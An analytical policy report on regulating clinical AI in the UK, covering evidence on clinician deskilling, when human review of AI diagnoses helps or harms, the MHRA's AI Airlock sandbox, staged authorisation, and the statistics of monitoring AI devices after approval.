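A doctor who can no longer do a task well is also bad at checking the AI's work. The best-known evidence that AI can erode clinical skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

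*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after.

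The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients before they had AI to 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which is higher than 22.4% but no better than the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

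The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those assisted by AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier, whether or not they used AI. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to settle this. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

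A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
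|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were about as good after losing the AI as before getting it. The experienced doctors did not benefit significantly at any stage.

This does not rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final measurements, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any lapse in attention may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital whose AI system breaks down for a month, but it is less reassuring about oversight,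 because doctors who supervise AI keep using it, as the Polish doctors did.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The long-term risk may be greatest for trainees, but neither study followed them for a whole career. techUK's *The safeguard that's eating itself*, an article by a data scientist, argues that people develop judgement by doing the work. A radiologist who has never had to read scans alone may have little judgement to contribute. Hospitals could schedule regular sessions without AI, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand, but some patients would then go without a tool that might have helped them.

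### When the check makes the answer worse

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources scored 76%, and those with only the normal resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

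The doctors gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it did better alone than they did. Part of the reason is that the researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. In a later trial of 92 doctors by the same group, on decisions about treatment and further care, doctors did improve when they used GPT-4, and scored about the same as it did alone.

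*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Adding AI tended to help when the person was better alone, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better alone.

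A little arithmetic shows why. A doctor who reviews an AI's answers will correct some of its mistakes and spoil some of its correct answers. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the doctor corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, the review improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is larger than *a* × *s*. The table gives the largest share of correct answers that the doctor can spoil before the review does net harm:

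| AI's accuracy alone | If the doctor corrects half its mistakes | If the doctor corrects a fifth of its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 98% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

If an AI is right 98% of the time, a doctor who corrects half its mistakes but wrongly overrules one in 50 of its correct answers makes patients worse off on average. A rule requiring human oversight could therefore help patients when the AI is mediocre but start to harm them as the AI improves.

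The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. If a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, a doctor who prevents a few missed cancers but adds many unnecessary scans may lower accuracy and still help patients.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

The AI in these trials is now old. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians using textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

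*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the project, describes how the test works. The AI or the doctor starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. This is harder and more realistic than a written exam that supplies all the relevant facts at the start.

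But the simulation leaves out much of what doctors do, such as calming a frightened patient, noticing that someone looks grey, or deciding whether to believe a story that keeps changing. The journal also chooses its cases because they are unusual, so every patient in them has a condition worth reporting. In a GP's surgery, most people with a headache have nothing serious, and a system that pursued rare diseases in all of them would harm patients with needless tests.

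The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the doctors, who worked alone and without the specialists they would normally consult about hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored only 22% on the hard cases without reference materials, so their scores depended heavily on how much help they had. It also notes that the simulation could not show whether patients would be healthier. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to the system while doctors assess them independently.

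A separate study in *Science* compared an OpenAI model with physicians using records from 76 real emergency cases. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The Public's Radio's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* adds that the model worked from text alone, without the images, sounds and body language that doctors use.

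These results cast doubt on the assumption that clinicians diagnose more accurately than AI. They do not show that a clinician's check would lower the AI's accuracy, because the AI and the doctors worked separately. A doctor who is right only 36% of the time when working alone might still recognise some of the AI's mistakes.

### Where to keep the human decision

One option is to keep a human making the decision in every case. This is close to the position of ai@cam, which writes that an AI-enabled NHS "should not mean machines making more decisions". The best argument for this is that AI mistakes can spread in a way that doctors' mistakes do not. A tired radiologist might miss one tumour, but a faulty software update could cause the same kind of tumour to be missed in a hundred hospitals on the same morning. Clinicians who still make the decisions have some chance of noticing the fault.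 Every patient would also have someone who had considered their case and could explain what happened.

Where the AI is more accurate alone than with a doctor, requiring human oversight would give some patients a worse diagnosis so that others could have a human decision. Oversight also takes clinicians' time, and the trials of automation bias suggest that they would sometimes accept the AI's output without properly checking it.

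Regulators could instead require a human decision only where it adds accuracy or legitimacy. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time overall but only 70% of the time in the 5% of cases that it marks as uncertain. Those cases contain three-quarters of its mistakes. A doctor who reviewed only those cases and corrected half the mistakes in them could wrongly overrule up to 21% of the correct answers before introducing more mistakes than they fixed. Reviewing fewer cases would also give the doctor time to think about each one.

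Sweden has tested something similar in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Compared with the usual method, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and cancers between screenings were no more common. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports focusing human attention on the riskiest cases, but it didn't test removing human readers.

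Reviewing only the uncertain cases misses the errors an AI makes with high confidence, because nobody checks them. Some decisions also need a person for reasons other than accuracy. Whether to stop treating a dying patient depends on what the patient values and what the family can accept, so an AI's score on a diagnostic test does not show that it should make that decision.

Regulators could also let AI act alone in narrow tasks. In 2018 the FDA authorised one such system, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes. A GP's assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. In its main trial, it detected about 87% of patients who had the disease and cleared about 90% of those who did not. The strongest argument for this kind of use is access, because many people with diabetes miss their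 eye checks and might otherwise not be examined at all.

Someone could still be accountable for an AI's results without signing off each one. Hospital laboratories already release many routine blood results automatically when they fall within set limits, and the head of the laboratory is responsible for those limits and for the machines. A hospital could similarly name a person to decide which cases an AI may handle, watch its error rate and switch it off if needed. The maker of the eye system has agreed to accept liability for its performance. ai@cam insists that "accountability cannot be automated" and that someone must keep meaningful authority. A person who can stop the whole system arguably has more of that authority than a GP clicking through 80 results.

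The weakness is that whoever runs the system sees only averages. They may know that it misses 13% of cases but never learn which patients it missed. Patients who feel that something is wrong would therefore need an easy way to reach a human, and the hospital would need to check a sample of the people the system had cleared.

The evidence best supports keeping people involved where they improve results, and limiting autonomous use to narrow, easily audited tasks. But an AI's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell where a person will improve results. The MHRA could ask makers of higher-risk tools to test the AI alone, clinicians alone and both together on the same cases. That would be one of the "evidence requirements" ai@cam has in mind, although for some products the results might be a reason not to require a human check.

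## Can staged authorisation and continuous monitoring bring both speed and safety?

Even a well-designed test before launch measures only how a tool performs at the time. The Commission therefore wants the MHRA to let new AI tools into care in stages, and to keep measuring them for as long as hospitals use them. Patients could then get good tools sooner, and regulators could stop bad ones before they did much harm. This depends largely on how quickly anyone can tell good tools from bad ones once doctors are using them.

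### From first use to full approval

The Commission compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that British learner drivers put on their cars. The MHRA describes a new model going into use under close supervision and "tight guardrails", then getting fuller authorisation once it has proved to be safe and to work in real conditions.

Suppose the small company with the fracture program has built a new model that does well on stored X-rays but that no clinician has yet used with patients. The company would first have to persuade the MHRA that the model was ready for supervised use. The Commission did not say in its announcement how much evidence this would take, or which kinds of product could apply.

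The company would then need partner hospitals. HTN reports that the Commission suggested partnerships with healthcare providers that can demonstrate enough "AI readiness", but the standard, and who would judge it, are still undecided. The best-prepared hospitals probably have newer scanners and more radiologists than the rest, so a model could do well there and badly elsewhere. The MHRA could guard against this by including a few ordinary hospitals, and giving them extra help, before it gave full approval.

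Early use would come with extra risk controls. A hospital might use the fracture program only on X-rays of adult wrists and have a radiologist read each one before seeing the program's answer. Neither the Commission's announcement nor HTN's summary mentions a maximum number of patients or a time limit.

The evidence from this period would support the company's application for full authorisation. The MHRA would need to say beforehand what result was good enough. Otherwise the company could look through a year of data and present whichever measure made its product look best.

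The least clear part of the plan is what would happen if the model failed. A hospital could switch it off the same day, but somebody would also have to decide whether to re-examine the X-rays it had already cleared. A learner driver who fails the test can keep the L-plates and try again. If an AI company could do the same, a product that never proved itself might stay in use for years.

The government has promised only to explore staged authorisation, so the MHRA still has time to settle these points.

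### Updates, reports and fines

Once a product had full approval, its maker would still need to update it. The Commission wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes in advance, and predetermined change control plans are the obvious way to do this. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), a plan should set out the expected changes, the tests for them, the results that would block an update, and a way to go back to the previous version.

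By June 2026 the government had published draft regulations that would give these plans a legal basis, but only for products that an approved body oversees. They would not cover Class I devices or general laboratory tests, whose makers would lose little because no approved body reviews their updates anyway. But the products with the least outside checking before sale would also have the least when they are updated.

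The Commission also wants more regular reports on how AI devices are performing, and a process for manufacturers to report when a product's performance declines. Manufacturers in Great Britain already have to monitor their devices, but the MHRA says the current rules assume that changes in performance are discrete and detectable, and that action usually follows an identifiable incident. A program that gradually misses a few more cancers may never cause an identifiable incident.

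The searchable safety information on AI devices would build on the MHRA's Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects reported for each medicine. Such counts are easy to misread because a tool used in 80 hospitals will probably attract more reports than one used in two, even if it is safer. The service would be much more useful if it also showed how many patients each tool had assessed and which version was in use.

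The Commission did not announce how large its proposed fines for manufacturers would be. Fines would be most useful against companies that send performance data late or not at all, because the MHRA cannot monitor a product without that data. Fining companies for honestly reporting bad results would do harm, because it would give them a reason not to look for those results.

### What AI Airlock has tested

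The MHRA has been trying out some of these ideas since spring 2024 in AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox for testing products and rules together. Completing the programme does not mean a product is approved, and Citeline's *Pilot Phase For UK MHRA's AI Airlock To Get Underway Post-Summer* describes the sandbox as "not a route to market".

The pilot ran for a year and covered four products. At the end, the MHRA considered three problems critical and unresolved: keeping a product within its intended purpose, evaluating AI-powered laboratory tests, and managing updates and monitoring. Phase 2 addressed these problems and attracted 51 applications, about three-quarters of them from small or very small firms. The MHRA chose seven. Its *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) lists the participants as Tortus, Numan, Panakeia, Octopath, Deep X AI, Eye2Gene and NHS England.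 Three tested their products, and the other four only worked through scenarios with experts in workshops.

Results from Tortus, which makes a note-taking tool, are a good argument for monitoring products in use. The company tested two safety features in a controlled environment, and both worked. The one that removed invented content from the notes continued to work in real conditions. The other, meant to stop users from manipulating the tool, made no significant difference there because the doctors using it were not trying to manipulate it.

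Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes contained something that might fall outside the tool's intended purpose, such as a hint of a diagnosis, compared with 20% when guardrails were active. A regulator who exempted such a tool from device law based on the maker's stated purpose would miss such content.

The tool also achieved a precision score of 0.989, and experts at the workshop expected doctors to check such a reliable product less carefully over time. This is a problem for staged authorisation, which relies on close supervision. The MHRA suggests tracking signs of attention, such as how long doctors spend reviewing a note and how much they edit it.

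NHS England used the sandbox to design a change plan for software that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. The team considered, for example, whether a plan could allow it to replace the underlying language model with a newer one, and concluded that this could be a minor or a major change, depending on whether the new model came from the same family and reasoned in the same way. The plan used the same measures to monitor the software and to assess updates, including how often the software invented facts and how complete its summaries were. An update that failed on these measures could not go ahead.

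This design is sensible, but it still needs clinicians. In the sandbox, automatic scores could not replace their judgement of the summaries, and grading by another language model was not enough by itself.

Deep X AI, which makes a tool for skin lesions, raised a different kind of change. Its workshop discussed whether a plan could let doctors gradually stop confirming the tool's outputs as evidence built up. The software would stay the same, but a mistake would be more likely to reach a patient. The MHRA concluded that the technical type of a change does not, on its own, show how significant the change is.

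Other participants found it difficult even to define a fall in performance. Eye2Gene detects genetic eye diseases so rare that few patients are available, and many of those patients never get a definite diagnosis from a genetic test. Octopath, which analyses tissue samples, presented a model that found about 91% of what it should, but this figure varied notably from week to week as the patients changed. People would soon ignore an alarm that went off every time it dipped.

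These results are useful, but the sandbox did not test staged authorisation itself. Its "real-world" trials used retrospective or synthetic data, and the products were not used in decisions about patients, so the testing could not show whether supervision would catch a dangerous mistake in time. The agency Woodnewton, which evaluated Phase 2 for the MHRA, found that participants were very satisfied with the programme but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. Technical experts thought testing should take 6–12 months, longer than most participants had.

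Phase 3 focuses on monitoring products after sale and managing them over their working lives. Denniston told Healthcare Today that this was an early sign of the shift the Commission had recommended. Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reports government funding of £1.2 million a year until 2029. That is enough to study a small group of products, but not to monitor every AI device in the NHS.

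The MHRA planned to select the first participants in November 2026. Its *AI Airlock* page was still inviting applications on 9 November, and the agency appears not to have published any names by 5 December. On 23 November it opened a separate sandbox for mental health tools with the assessment body NICE. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, which means many products in this field already have users.

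### How long it takes to notice a problem

Even continuous monitoring can take years to reveal a problem with a tool, because detection depends on how many ill patients the tool has assessed, and most patients are not ill.

Suppose a program that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays had a sensitivity of 90% when the MHRA approved it, meaning that it found 90 of every 100 cancers. After a software update, its sensitivity falls to 85%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is approximately:

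*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 252

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the size of the fall. If 1% of patients have cancer, the hospital has to scan about 25,000 people to see 250 cancers. The table shows how long this takes if each hospital scans 5,000 people a year, with larger falls for comparison:

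| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cancers needed | Patients scanned | Time for one hospital | Time for 25 hospitals pooling data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 250 | 25,000 | 5 years | 10 weeks |
| 80% | 70 | 7,000 | 17 months | 3 weeks |
| 70% | 20 | 2,000 | 5 months | 6 days |

A single hospital could notice a disastrous fault within months, but it would probably have replaced the program before it could confirm a moderate one. Pooling data would also reduce the number of missed cancers. By the time the 25 hospitals had seen 250 cancers between them, the program would have missed about 12 more than it should have. If each hospital kept its own data and waited five years, the total across all 25 would be more than 300.

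No hospital can do this monitoring alone, which supports the Cambridge argument. A company could pool data from its own customers, but it has a commercial reason to interpret ambiguous results in its product's favour. An independent body could collect the same figures for every product and compare them.

Monitoring also requires a true diagnosis for every case. Patients whose X-rays the program flags usually have a CT scan, which shows whether they have cancer. Those it clears go home, and a missed cancer may not come to light for a year or more. A hospital that counted only the cancers it confirmed among flagged patients would calculate a sensitivity of 100%, however many the program had missed. Checking a random sample of the cleared patients would find only some of the missed cancers. If the program missed 37 cancers among 25,000 people, checking one in ten of those it cleared would find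 about four. Linking the program's results to cancer registries would find most of them, but only after the patients' illnesses had developed.

Detecting the same fall in a smaller group would take even longer. For a group that makes up 3% of patients, the 25 hospitals would need more than six years. Participants at Deep X AI's workshop discussed using data from other countries to monitor its tool on darker skin, because British data is scarce. This may be the only practical option for some groups, but it would work only if the foreign clinics use similar cameras and see similar patients.

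False alarms would also add up. If the MHRA tested 100 tools every three months and none of them had changed, about five would trigger an alarm each time, or about 20 a year. The MHRA could demand stronger evidence before acting, but it would then detect real problems later.

Hospitals can get an earlier warning from figures that don't require a diagnosis, such as the share of X-rays a program flags. If that share is normally 5% and drops to 3% after a hospital buys a new scanner, staff could notice within about two months. The drop would be a good reason to check whether the program was missing cancers, though it wouldn't be proof, because the patients might have changed.

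The fracture program is much easier to monitor. If a quarter of the wrist X-rays it reads show a fracture, only 1,000 X-rays will provide 250 cases, and doctors usually know within days or weeks whether there was a fracture. Monitoring can therefore replace more of the pre-sale evidence for fractures than for lung cancer.

### What happened elsewhere

The United States has gone further than Britain in agreeing updates in advance. Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022. A company can ask the FDA to approve its plan along with the product, and then only updates outside the plan need the usual review.

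The American system shows that a regulator can give companies certainty about updates without giving up control of the product's purpose. It is harder to tell whether the system makes products better, because the FDA does not routinely publish the results of updates made under a plan. Britain could easily improve on this by putting the results in the public safety service that the Commission wants.

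NICE has used a British version of conditional access since 2022. In an early value assessment, it reviews a promising technology with limited evidence and may recommend that the NHS use it while the company collects more. NICE sets out what evidence is missing and can withdraw its recommendation if the company does not provide it. In January 2025 it recommended four AI programs for detecting fractures on this basis. Doctors would still read the X-rays, so the risk was fairly low, and emergency departments miss some fractures.

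NICE was more cautious about lung cancer, concluding in September 2023 that AI for chest X-rays in patients referred by GPs needed more research before the NHS could adopt it. NHS England had announced its £21 million fund for chest AI three months earlier, and the fund went ahead. The later randomised trial found no significant reduction in the time to diagnosis, which suggests that NICE was right to wait. A staged process has limited value if another part of the health service can pay for wide use before the evidence arrives.

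These assessments are also less risky than staged authorisation would be, because the NHS still cannot use a product until it has any approval that device law requires.

The longest experience of early approval comes from US drug regulation. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to give accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better. Accelerated approval has brought some excellent drugs to patients early, including imatinib for a form of leukaemia.

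But companies often finished the confirmatory trials late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete trials, and about a third had missed a planned completion date. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer drug approvals for more than five years. Only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, although the FDA had converted 29 to full approval.

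Removing a drug that failed could also take years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. A large trial reported in 2019 that it did not work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023, partly because the manufacturer contested its removal.

A company with a product already on sale has little reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made it quicker to withdraw that approval. The MHRA could copy the first rule by barring hospitals from switching on a partly authorised tool until the system for collecting data is working.

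One advantage of AI over drugs is that a hospital can record every result automatically, so evidence could accumulate without a separate trial. But these records only show the program's outputs, and somebody still has to find out whether they were right.

### What recalls reveal

The best evidence on early failures of AI devices comes from American recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, which means testing on real patients or their data.

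These findings support the case for staged authorisation. If many faults appear in a product's first year, it makes sense to limit the number of patients exposed to it during that year. The findings also suggest that some products went on sale with faults that a test would have revealed.

The study cannot show that the missing tests caused the recalls. Publicly listed companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products had more users. A recall can also be as minor as a software correction, and a prompt one may be a sign that monitoring is working.

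Recalls cover only the faults that somebody noticed. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports of problems, nearly all of them about a handful of products. The other devices probably caused more problems than were reported. The FDA's reporting system, like Britain's, is designed for identifiable incidents and is poor at revealing a gradual loss of accuracy.

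The FDA seems to agree that this is a gap. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect when it drifts. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, told the MHRA that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He sells monitoring, but his experience matches what the sandbox found.

### When early access moves the risk onto patients

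Some facts about an AI tool only become clear in real use, such as whether doctors on a busy ward still check its output after six months. More testing on stored scans would not reveal this, so waiting for those tests would delay the benefit to patients without making anyone safer. Supervised early use can provide both speed and safety in such cases.

A company can answer other questions before any patient is involved. For example, it can use stored X-rays to test whether its program misses tumours on images from an older scanner. If the MHRA let the company skip that test because monitoring would catch the problem later, the product would arrive slightly sooner, but after approval patients would bear a risk that the company could have removed in a few days.

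The number of hospitals in the first stage also affects how soon they discover a fault and how many cancers the program misses before then. Suppose the lung cancer program's maker claims a sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure is 85% from the start, and diagnoses take six months to confirm. Five hospitals would need a year to see 250 cancers and another six months to confirm them. By then the program would have missed about 19 more cancers than it would have at the claimed sensitivity. With 100 hospitals, it would take less than three weeks to see 250 cancers, plus the same six months to confirm them. They would discover the fault almost a year earlier, but the program would already have missed nearly 140 more cancers than at the claimed sensitivity.

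The smaller release is safer if the program is bad, but if it is good, patients at the other 95 hospitals wait 18 months for something that could have helped them. Staged authorisation therefore reduces the conflict between speed and safety without removing it. The MHRA would have to choose the number of hospitals, and it should choose fewer when a mistake would be hard to reverse and it would take a long time to find out whether the program works.

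It also matters who loses from delay. If a company can go on selling a partly authorised tool until the MHRA proves that it doesn't work, the company gains from slow and inconclusive data, as some drug companies did. If the authorisation instead ended on a fixed date unless the company had produced the agreed evidence, the company would have a strong reason to collect it on time. The MHRA would need enough staff to judge the evidence before that date, or hospitals would lose good tools because of a queue at the regulator.
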